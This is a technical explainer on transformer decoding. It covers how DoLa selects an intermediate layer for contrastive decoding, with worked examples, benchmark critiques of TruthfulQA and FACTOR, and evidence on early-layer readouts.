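# Choosing a layer in language model decoding: early exit, contrastive decoding and the location of knowledge

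## Background: layers, early predictions and contrastive decoding

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose the next token. Most decoding methods use only the probabilities from the network's last layer. A smaller group uses predictions from an earlier layer. Some of these methods stop at that layer to save computation. Others subtract the earlier prediction from the final one, in the hope that the result is more factual.

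The best-known subtracting method is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which Chuang, Xie and colleagues presented in *DoLa* (2023). It assumes that factual knowledge enters the computation at identifiable layers, and that a simple rule can find the layer just before that point. Testing this requires access to a model's internal states, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, of up to about 70 billion parameters. The findings may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

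### From text to a next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

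Each layer returns a vector of the same length as the one it received, because all it does is add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running total the residual stream and write a layer as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

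Here $x^{l}$ is the current token's vector after layer $l$, and $X^{l-1}$ collects the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones.

The first addition comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Each of the layer's several attention heads computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the mix to the current vector. In "The capital of Washington State is", attention moves information about "capital" and "Washington" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word.

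The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the block as a kind of memory, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the input and the block adds the matching row of the second matrix when that pattern is present. Much of the talk about facts being "stored" at particular layers comes from this interpretation.

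After the last layer comes the output head, also called the unembedding matrix. It multiplies the final vector, usually after a rescaling step called layer normalization, and yields one raw score per vocabulary item. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

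Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy decoding is still widely used, although choosing the best token at each step may not lead to the best sentence.

### Reading the prediction before the last layer

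The output head can multiply the vector from any layer because all the vectors have the same number of entries, but the result may not be meaningful. For example, a network could rotate its vector at every layer and undo all the rotations at the end. It would produce exactly the same text as an ordinary transformer, but applying the output head to the vector from a middle layer would give nonsense.

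Real transformers mostly don't behave like this, probably because each layer only adds to a vector. This leaves most of the vector unchanged, so a direction that stands for a certain word at the last layer tends to stand for something similar a few layers earlier. Chuang and colleagues give this as the reason the trick works even without special training.

The next-token distribution that results from applying the output head to an intermediate layer is an early readout, and the technique, which dates from 2020, goes by the name logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make its meaning exact. The final vector equals the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those later additions to zero:

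$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output head and LN the layer normalization. An early readout is thus the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer contributed nothing. Leave the normalization aside, and the final logits minus the early logits equal the output head applied to the sum of the later layers' additions. This is what makes subtraction attractive as a way of isolating what the later layers contribute. With normalization the equality is only approximate, since the two vectors get rescaled by different amounts.

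Developers train the output head on the last layer only, however, and the readout can go badly wrong at other layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token. They also found that in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout's average token frequencies differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Even when a readout looks sensible, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026).

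Early exit means using an early readout to produce text, either in place of the final layer's prediction or alongside it. Researchers often use the term for the readout itself, though a readout is only a measurement and doesn't change how the system produces text.

There are two reasons to read a prediction from an intermediate layer. The first is speed. If the readout at layer 16 of 32 already gives nearly all the probability to "the", and the later layers would leave it there, running them wastes computation. Systems built for speed therefore add a test of when it is safe to stop. The second reason is to get a weaker prediction to contrast with the final one, which still requires running every layer. For speed, the early prediction has to be as good as the final one, while for contrast it has to be worse in a way that makes the comparison useful.

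### Contrastive decoding with two models

The idea of subtracting a weaker prediction is older than DoLa and at first involved no intermediate layers. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran two separate models side by side: a large "expert", such as OPT-13B with 13 billion parameters, and a small "amateur", such as OPT-125M with 125 million. Each candidate token $v$ gets the score

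$$\log p_{\text{EXP}}(v) - \log p_{\text{AMA}}(v)$$

so that a token does well if the expert gives it much more probability than the amateur does.

Contrastive decoding is meant to reduce the dull, repetitive text that greedy decoding tends to produce, especially from small models. When both models rank a repeated word first, the expert often gives it less probability than the amateur does and leaves some for better words. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's then ranks those better words first. In an example from Li and colleagues, the expert put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the text. The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1, but it scored highest by a wide margin after the subtraction. DoLa builds on their other argument, that a large model has learned facts that a small one has not, so the gap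 between the two models' log-probabilities should be wide on tokens that express those facts.

Used alone, the score fails in two ways. It can be too high for implausible tokens. The token "NetMessage" was absurd in that same context, and the expert gave it a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The amateur gave it even less, about $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so the ratio between the two gave it the highest score of all. The score can also be too low for easy tokens. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the ending "orn", so its score is close to zero and bad continuations score higher. Li and colleagues therefore admit only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's, with $\alpha = 0.1$. This plausibility constraint excludes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn".

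Human raters judged the resulting text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most likely tokens, and preferred it 2.6 times as often on average. This is good evidence about coherence in news, Wikipedia and story text, but not about factual accuracy, which the raters did not score.

A bigger gap in size between the expert and the amateur generally worked better, and Li and colleagues chose the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur. The text got worse when the amateur was an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences. The amateur has to share the expert's faults but not its strengths, and an n-gram model makes too many errors of its own to reveal the expert's. DoLa keeps the subtraction and the plausibility constraint but uses an earlier layer of the expert as the amateur. It calls this the premature layer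 and subtracts its prediction from that of the final layer, which it calls the mature layer.

### What TruthfulQA and FACTOR reward

Most claims that such methods make text more factual rest on two benchmarks, and they reward rather different things.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions target imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that models are likely to give because they are frequent in human writing. Larger models of the time did worse than smaller ones. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

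In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answers, and human raters or a fine-tuned model give them two scores. The truthful score is the share of answers that assert nothing false, and "No comment" counts as truthful. The informative score is the share that tell the reader something relevant to the question. Papers often also report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The two scores have to be read together, because a method can raise one while lowering the other. When Chuang and colleagues used contrastive decoding with LLaMA-33B as the expert and LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the truthful score rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the informative score fell from 69.0% to 45.0%. The share of "I have no comment" answers rose from 38.1% to 62.7%.

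The multiple-choice version involves no writing. The evaluator feeds the model each reference answer separately, records how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the question, and computes up to three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. It rewards getting one comparison right and ignores the margin.
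- MC2, the measure in the original paper, adds up the probabilities of all the true answers and divides by the total for all answers, true and false. It rewards moving probability towards true answers, whichever answer comes first.
- MC3, as *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) uses it, is the average share of true answers that score above the false ones. It rewards ranking many true answers well, including awkward paraphrases.

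Suppose a question has two true answers with probabilities 0.030 and 0.005, the first being the best answer, and three false ones with 0.020, 0.015 and 0.010. MC1 is 1, MC2 is 0.44 and MC3 is 0.5. If the most probable false answer rises from 0.020 to 0.031, MC1 and MC3 both fall to 0, because both depend on that answer's rank, while MC2 falls only to 0.38. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as more sensitive to fluctuations and MC2 and MC3 as relatively stable. That seems right for MC2, but in this example MC3 is no more stable than MC1. One weakness of MC2 is that it depends on the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order, so a method can change it merely by compressing or stretching the scores. The measures can also move in opposite directions. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B lost 1.2 points on MC1 and gained 12.8 on MC2.

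The reference answers have problems too. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without using the questions. It would do this by comparing the options, for instance ruling out those that paraphrase each other. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models scored very similarly on both versions and concluded that past results were probably valid. The flaw is also less of a concern for the DoLa line of work because a model that scores each answer separately does not have the other options in its input.

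A later finding is harder to dismiss. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as negations, hedges and length. It told true from false answers in the new version 68.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, again without the questions. Negation was the most informative feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. Some of this gap is expected, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no". Still, a decoding method that only made "No" a more likely opening could gain points on TruthfulQA, and the gain would look like factual knowledge.

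FACTOR tests more ordinary facts. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took a sentence from a real document, kept the text before it as a prompt, and had a language model write false variants that differ by a small edit. In one example, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a false variant changes the year to 1987. Each example has the true sentence and three false ones. The model being tested scores a point if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, so chance is 25%. FACTOR has 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert question answering. Chuang and colleagues used the Wikipedia and news sets.

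The only score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the true sentence more probability than its false near copies. Since the four sentences share most of their words, differences of style matter less than in TruthfulQA. The false versions are not popular beliefs, so a model that has learned its training text well should do better on FACTOR, and larger models did. Muhlgay and colleagues also had people annotate 1,200 generated completions. They found that FACTOR accuracy tracked the factuality of free text better than did perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. That makes FACTOR useful, but it still tests how a model ranks sentences it did not write.

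None of these scores directly measures anything about layers. With two models, the amateur is chosen from a few candidates, and one can read what each of them writes. LLaMA-65B has 80 layers, and the best one to subtract may change with every token. At each token, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose early prediction differs most from the final one. No dataset records the layer at which a fact enters a network, so there is no known correct layer to compare with DoLa's choice.

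## How DoLa picks a layer, and the argument behind it

DoLa chooses its premature layer separately for each token, so it may subtract layer 16 for one token and layer 28 for the next. Chuang and colleagues' method needs no extra training, but it rests on several assumptions about how facts build up across layers.

### The algorithm step by step

At each token the model first runs all its layers in the ordinary way, which gives the final distribution $q_N$. The output head then turns the vector $h_j$ after each candidate layer $j$ into an early readout:

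$$q_j = \text{softmax}(W_U h_j), \qquad j \in \mathcal{J}$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the candidate bucket, and layer 0 is the token's initial embedding. The logit lens first rescales $h_j$ with layer normalization. The implementation that Hugging Face distributes for its Transformers library skips that step for the intermediate layers and multiplies the raw vector by the output head. If the early vectors are much shorter than the final one, the early logits will be small and the readout nearly flat.

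The premature layer $M$ is the candidate whose readout lies furthest from the final distribution:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities for each token and averages it, weighting by the first distribution. The KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, and it is infinite if the second gives zero probability to a token that the first allows. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average. *AdaCAD* (2024), a decoding method that uses the measure to balance a supplied text against the model's own knowledge, defines it in the standard way. With $R$ for the average, the definition is:

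$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{R(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they have no token in common, because each distribution then gives its own tokens exactly twice the probability that their average does.

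Next, every token $v$ gets a score:

$$F(v) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)} & \text{if } q_N(v) \ge 0.1 \, \max_w q_N(w) \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DoLa uses Li and colleagues' score and plausibility constraint, with the premature layer as the amateur. The constraint keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Once the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability, about 91%, it is the only token that remains, and the choice of layer makes no difference. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Chuang and colleagues gave excluded tokens a score of $-1000$ instead of $-\infty$, because a single excluded token would otherwise give a whole reference answer a probability of zero.

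A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Exponentiating the logarithm of a ratio gives back the ratio, so this step amounts to dividing each surviving token's final probability by its premature one and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{q_N(v)/q_M(v)}{\sum_{w \text{ kept}} q_N(w)/q_M(w)}$$

Chuang and colleagues also found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty of 1.2 to lower the scores of tokens that had already appeared. Hugging Face's library applies the penalty just before the softmax, dividing positive scores by 1.2 and multiplying negative ones by 1.2. Because the penalty acts on the contrast score rather than the ordinary logit, it has no effect on a token whose probability is the same at both layers, since that token's score is zero. A repeated token that became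 four times as probable between the layers has its score reduced from 1.39 to 1.16, as if its probability had risen only 3.2-fold. The penalty improved DoLa's results on two reasoning benchmarks and worsened those of ordinary decoding, so DoLa's reasoning scores depend partly on the penalty and not only on the contrast between layers.

Hugging Face's code also averages the divergences over all the texts in a batch and uses a single premature layer for the whole batch at each step. The answer to one prompt can therefore depend on which other prompts run alongside it.

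### Buckets and the fixed-layer variant

The rule searches only part of the network. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers of each LLaMA model into equal buckets: two for the 32-layer LLaMA-7B (layers 0–15 and 16–31), two for the 40-layer LLaMA-13B, three for the 60-layer LLaMA-33B and four for the 80-layer LLaMA-65B. To save time, they considered only even-numbered layers, which leaves eight candidates in each bucket of the smallest model and ten in each bucket of the others.

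DoLa uses the divergence only to pick a layer within a bucket, which is a region of the network that Chuang and colleagues chose using benchmark scores on validation data, meaning examples set aside for choosing settings. For TruthfulQA, they split the questions into two halves and used the MC3 score on one half to choose the bucket for the other. For FACTOR, they used the news and Wikipedia sets as validation data for each other. For reasoning, they used a sample of training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

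The best bucket depended on the task. The top bucket worked best on TruthfulQA for all four LLaMA models, and the bottom bucket on FACTOR and the reasoning benchmarks. Chuang and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers depend on a few key facts, whereas FACTOR's long sentences contain many ordinary words that are better contrasted with a low layer. That is plausible, but if so, the best bucket does not show where facts enter the computation. The names and dates in a FACTOR sentence pass through the same layers as those in a TruthfulQA answer. If the top bucket is the best one for facts, then the bottom bucket works better on FACTOR because of the other words.

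Newer models don't follow the same pattern. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, chose DoLa's bucket by validation for ten models. These are five of their results:

| Model | Layers | Candidates chosen for TruthfulQA | Candidates chosen for FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 16–30 | 0–14 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 16–30 | 0–14 |
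| Gemma-7B | 28 | 14–26 | 14–26 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0–14 | 0–14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–14 | 16–30 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B reverses the original split, so answer length can't fully explain the choice of bucket. With only two buckets, some of these choices may also be close to random.

The bucket's lower edge matters a great deal because the divergence rule tends to pick the layer there. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest candidate, in more than 80% of cases. In those cases, the even division of the stack into buckets mostly determines the layer, and a bucket starting at layer 12 might well have given layer 12.

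Hugging Face's version offers two preset buckets of candidate layers, "low" and "high". For models of up to 40 layers, they are the bottom and top halves. For deeper models they are the first and last 20 layers, so the middle 40 layers of an 80-layer model are never candidates unless the user lists them. The documentation recommends "low" for long reasoning answers and "high" for short ones. The code also leaves out layer 0 when a model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and output head, because multiplying an embedding by that matrix mostly gives back the input token instead of predicting the next one.

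DoLa-static is a simpler variant that subtracts the same layer at every token. The user tries each layer on validation data and keeps the best. This took 16 to 40 runs for the LLaMA models, compared with 2 to 4 runs to choose a bucket for the dynamic version. As Chuang explains in *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, the number of layers the user lists determines the method. Listing one layer gives ordinary decoding, and listing "16,32" gives DoLa-static, with layer 16 subtracted from layer 32. A longer list gives the dynamic version, with the last layer as the mature one and the others as candidates. Chuang and colleagues preferred the dynamic version because the best fixed layer varied with the data, even between two random samples of GSM8K questions.

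### The argument in four premises

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. In their example "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it reads naturally in the sentence, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the higher layers. Subtracting an early layer cancels Seattle's steady advantage and leaves Olympia's rise. For this to work in general, four things have to be true:

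1. Facts are added in particular layers.
2. Some earlier layer holds a plausible but less factual guess.
3. The candidate with the largest divergence from the final layer is that earlier layer.
4. Subtracting its guess from the final prediction isolates the fact.

Chuang and colleagues cited three earlier findings to support the claim that facts are added in particular layers. Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, encodes grammatical information such as parts of speech in its early layers and meaning in its later ones. Dai and colleagues (2022) located "knowledge neurons", individual units linked to particular facts, in BERT's topmost layers. Meng and colleagues (2022) altered certain feed-forward layers in a GPT-style model, which changed facts that the model stated.

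The abstract sums this up by saying that factual knowledge has "generally been shown to be localized to particular transformer layers". That is stronger than the three findings allow. Two of them concern BERT, which doesn't generate text from left to right as LLaMA does. The findings also differ on location, with Dai and colleagues pointing to the topmost layers and Meng and colleagues to the middle ones. Also, the layer that stores a fact may not be the layer where the output head can decode it. A middle layer may retrieve "Olympia" in a form that the output head can't decode until ten layers later, and DoLa depends entirely on what the output head can decode.

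DoLa needs a layer whose guess is plausible but less factual, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, and this requirement is hard to meet. A small amateur model can at least predict text, because its developers trained it to. But the readout at layer 16 may contain no sensible guess, or it may already contain the right answer.

Chuang and colleagues choose the layer with the largest divergence because, they reason, the more the prediction changes after a layer, the more likely the change is to include facts that the layer lacked. They supported this by observing that in LLaMA-7B the divergence stays high into the late layers for names and dates, but drops early for words such as "the". However, divergence measures only how much a prediction changes, and an early readout can be far from the final one either because it lacks a fact or because it is noise.

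The rule also doesn't quite match its motivation. Chuang and colleagues want to contrast the layers before and after a sudden change, but the rule compares each candidate only with the final layer, not with its neighbours. Suppose the divergences from the final layer at layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 are 0.60, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.10. The sudden change comes after layer 24, so layer 24 is the one to subtract, but the rule picks layer 16, which has the largest divergence. The rule also picks the lowest layer when the prediction moves steadily towards its final form, because that layer is then the furthest from the final one. This may be why the choice is so often at the bucket's edge.

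The subtraction isolates everything the later layers changed, which can include grammar, style or confidence as well as facts. Chuang and colleagues were more cautious on their conference poster, where they presented it as a hypothesis that contrasting layers around a sharp change makes a model more factual.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The model has to complete a sentence about the capital of Washington State, and its vocabulary has only four tokens. The final layer prefers Seattle, so ordinary greedy decoding gets the answer wrong. There are three candidate layers:

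| Layer | Seattle | Olympia (correct) | Tacoma | Nonsense word | Divergence from final layer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.096 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.118 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.031 |

DoLa is meant to pick a layer like A, which favours Seattle and gives Olympia very little probability. Layer B favours no answer. Layer C already ranks the right answer first, but later layers lower its rank.

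To find the divergence for layer A, average its distribution with the final one, which gives 0.525, 0.25, 0.145 and 0.08. Then compare each distribution with that average:

$$\text{KL}(q_N \,\|\, R) = 0.50\log\tfrac{0.50}{0.525} + 0.40\log\tfrac{0.40}{0.25} + 0.09\log\tfrac{0.09}{0.145} + 0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.08} \approx 0.0999$$

$$\text{KL}(q_A \,\|\, R) = 0.55\log\tfrac{0.55}{0.525} + 0.10\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.25} + 0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.145} + 0.15\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.08} \approx 0.0926$$

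Half the sum is 0.096. For layer B the two terms are 0.1440 and 0.0929, and half their sum is 0.118. For layer C they are 0.0334 and 0.0293, which gives 0.031. Layer B has the largest divergence, so the rule picks B.

The plausibility constraint requires a final probability of at least 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes the nonsense word. Dividing the other three final probabilities by the premature ones, and then rescaling, gives these results:

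| Layer subtracted | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50/0.55 = 0.91, rescaled to 0.17 | 0.40/0.10 = 4.00, rescaled to 0.75 | 0.09/0.20 = 0.45, rescaled to 0.08 | Olympia |
| B | 0.50/0.25 = 2.00, rescaled to 0.51 | 0.40/0.25 = 1.60, rescaled to 0.40 | 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, rescaled to 0.09 | Seattle |
| C | 0.50/0.30 = 1.67, rescaled to 0.55 | 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, rescaled to 0.30 | 0.09/0.20 = 0.45, rescaled to 0.15 | Seattle |

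Layer A would have corrected the answer, but the rule chose layer B, and subtracting that layer leaves the ordinary distribution almost unchanged. A perfectly flat readout can't affect a greedy choice, because subtracting it divides every probability by the same constant, which doesn't change their order. The example contradicts only the premise that the largest divergence identifies a suitable layer, since such a layer exists and subtracting it works.

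Picking the layer with the smallest divergence wouldn't help either, because it would select C and cut Olympia's probability from 0.40 to 0.30. The useful layer, A, has the middle value, so neither extreme identifies it. Choosing C is also a worse mistake than choosing B, because subtracting C makes the model less likely to give the right answer, while subtracting B only wastes a little computation. A good bucket can make up for a weak rule. If the bucket had contained only A and C, DoLa's rule would have picked A.

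The rule favors flat readouts even more strongly when the vocabulary is a realistic size. LLaMA's has 32,000 tokens. If layer B's probability is spread evenly over all of them and the final distribution stays the same, the two distributions hardly overlap. Layer B's divergence then rises from 0.118 to about 0.69, almost the maximum, while layer A's stays at 0.096.

Something close to layer B occurs in practice. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of DoLa's early readouts on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy is higher for flatter distributions, and the early readouts averaged 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. A perfectly even distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. Missing layer normalization may be part of the cause, since Yu and colleagues generated text with Hugging Face's implementation and, in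 one example, even the highest early logits were below 0.3.

That implementation also departs from the Jensen-Shannon formula by putting the average first in each KL term instead of second. In the invented example, this gives 0.126 for layer A, 0.176 for B and 0.034 for C, so the implementation still picks B, but by a wider margin.

The subtraction can go wrong even with a layer that comes before the fact appears. If layer A instead gave Tacoma 0.01 and the nonsense word 0.34, with everything else unchanged, Tacoma's ratio would be 0.09/0.01 = 9, more than twice Olympia's 4, and Tacoma would win with a probability of about 0.65. The later layers raise the probability of both cities, perhaps raising Tacoma's only because it is a city in the right state. The contrast favors the larger relative rise, whether or not it reflects a fact.

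### The results reported in 2023

DoLa attracted attention because its scores were good. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the share of answers both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points for the four LLaMA models. Chuang and colleagues reported these scores, in percent, for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
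| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The combined score improved most at 33B, where the gain came from the model declining to answer less often. "I have no comment" fell from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%, while the share of answers containing something false rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from fewer false answers.

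Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy on FACTOR rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. On GSM8K, the three larger models gained 1.3 to 2.8 points, but LLaMA-7B lost 0.3.

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa increased decoding time by only 1% to 8%. The extra work is applying the output head to each candidate layer and comparing the resulting distributions. Later measurements were higher. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa took 24% longer than ordinary decoding with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, and in Yu and colleagues' test it slowed text generation from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second.

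## What reading the intermediate layers shows

DoLa could improve benchmark scores for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave. Early readouts allow a more direct check of their explanation. If facts enter at particular layers, a readout from below those layers should give a sensible but less factual guess. The probability of the correct answer should then rise while that of the wrong answer stays level, as with Olympia and Seattle in Chuang and colleagues' illustration. This evidence is observational, because researchers record what the output head predicts from each layer's vector without changing anything in the network.

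### DoLa's divergence map

Chuang and colleagues based their observation about names and dates on a single example from LLaMA-7B. Asked who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in which year, the model answered Wole Soyinka, in 1986. For each token of the answer, the researchers computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the final layer and every even-numbered layer before it. The divergence was still very high in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but it became very small from the middle layers on for "was", "the", "to" and "in". They took the early drop as a sign that the choice of word was already fixed by that point.

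Some other words fit this pattern less well. "Nobel Prize" is a name, but its divergence also became small from the middle layers onward, because the model could copy it from the question. So the divergence seems to track how hard a token is to predict from the text so far, and needing a fact is only one reason a token can be hard to predict.

They followed the example with a count, using 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with the names of people, places and organisations marked. For each token, they noted which even-numbered layer's readout lay furthest from the final distribution. Grouped into ranges, the results were:

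| Layer furthest from the final one | Name tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| 2–20 | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 22–28 | 32.2% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The difference between names and other words is large and in the direction DoLa predicts. Chuang and colleagues point out one source of noise. They ran LLaMA-7B on existing sentences instead of having it write its own, and they sorted the tokens by the word that came next in the text, which was not always the word the model predicted. If the model predicted "the" and the text had "London", the token counted as a name.

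Uncertainty alone could also produce some of the gap between the two columns, regardless of any facts involved. Names are hard to guess, so the final prediction before a name is often spread over many tokens, which makes it closer to a flat one. If layer 0's readout is perfectly flat over 32,000 tokens and the final prediction puts everything on one token, the divergence between them is 0.69, which is practically the maximum, so no later layer can be noticeably further away. If the final prediction is instead spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the divergence falls to 0.62, and a late layer with a sharp but different prediction can be further from it than layer 0 is.

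### Why layer 0 is a special case

Layer 0 comes before attention has moved any information between words, so in LLaMA the layer-0 vector for "is" is the same in "The capital of Washington State is" as in any other sentence. The output head can at best use this vector to predict which words tend to follow "is". When layer 0's prediction is the furthest from the final one, as it was for three quarters of the tokens outside names, this shows only that the sentence affected the prediction.

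In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output head, layer 0 is worse than uninformative. The logit of each candidate token $v$ is then the dot product of its embedding with that of the current token $t$:

$$z_v = e_v \cdot e_t$$

The current token's own logit is the squared length of its vector, which is usually larger than its dot product with any other token's vector. For example, a toy vocabulary might have the vectors (2, 1) for "cat", (1, 2) for "sat" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". After "cat", the logits are 5 for "cat", 4 for "sat" and 1.5 for "the", so the readout gives "cat" a probability of about 0.72.

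The word just written is rarely the right next word, so a layer 0 readout that predicts it differs greatly from the final prediction at almost every token. DoLa's rule would keep choosing layer 0, and subtracting its prediction would do little except discourage the model from repeating the last word. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded layer 0 when they tried DoLa on MPT-7B, which uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings.

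### Flat readouts and late answers in newer models

In newer models, the early readouts look even less like plausible guesses. Yu and colleagues, who measured the almost perfectly flat readouts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also compared the 25 highest-ranked tokens in the early readout with the 25 highest-ranked in the final prediction. The lists shared 0.43 tokens on average. That is more than the 0.005 expected from two random draws out of 128,256 tokens, but most pairs of lists probably shared nothing. A weakened model can agree with the full model much more than this: when they removed some middle layers from the same model and ran the rest to the end, its top 25 tokens shared 15.5 with the full model's.

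They used Hugging Face's code, which leaves out the layer normalization, but that can't fully account for the mismatch. Normalization first divides the vector by a measure of its size, which stretches all the logits by the same factor and keeps their order, so skipping this step flattens the readout without changing its top 25. Normalization also multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, which can change the order, so skipping that step may explain some of the mismatch.

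Yu and colleagues also drew divergence maps like the one for Wole Soyinka, but the contrast between names and function words is much harder to find in theirs. In an answer about why matadors wave red capes, the divergence for "to" falls from 15.3 at layer 16 to 6.6 at layer 26, on the map's own scale. For "Kil", the first piece of "Kilimanjaro" in another answer, it falls from 7.0 to 3.0. Both drop to 43% of their starting value. The rule consistently chose layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the layers, whether or not the token carried a fact, and layer 0 when they were the lower half. These are only a few examples, but the original pattern also came from a single example.

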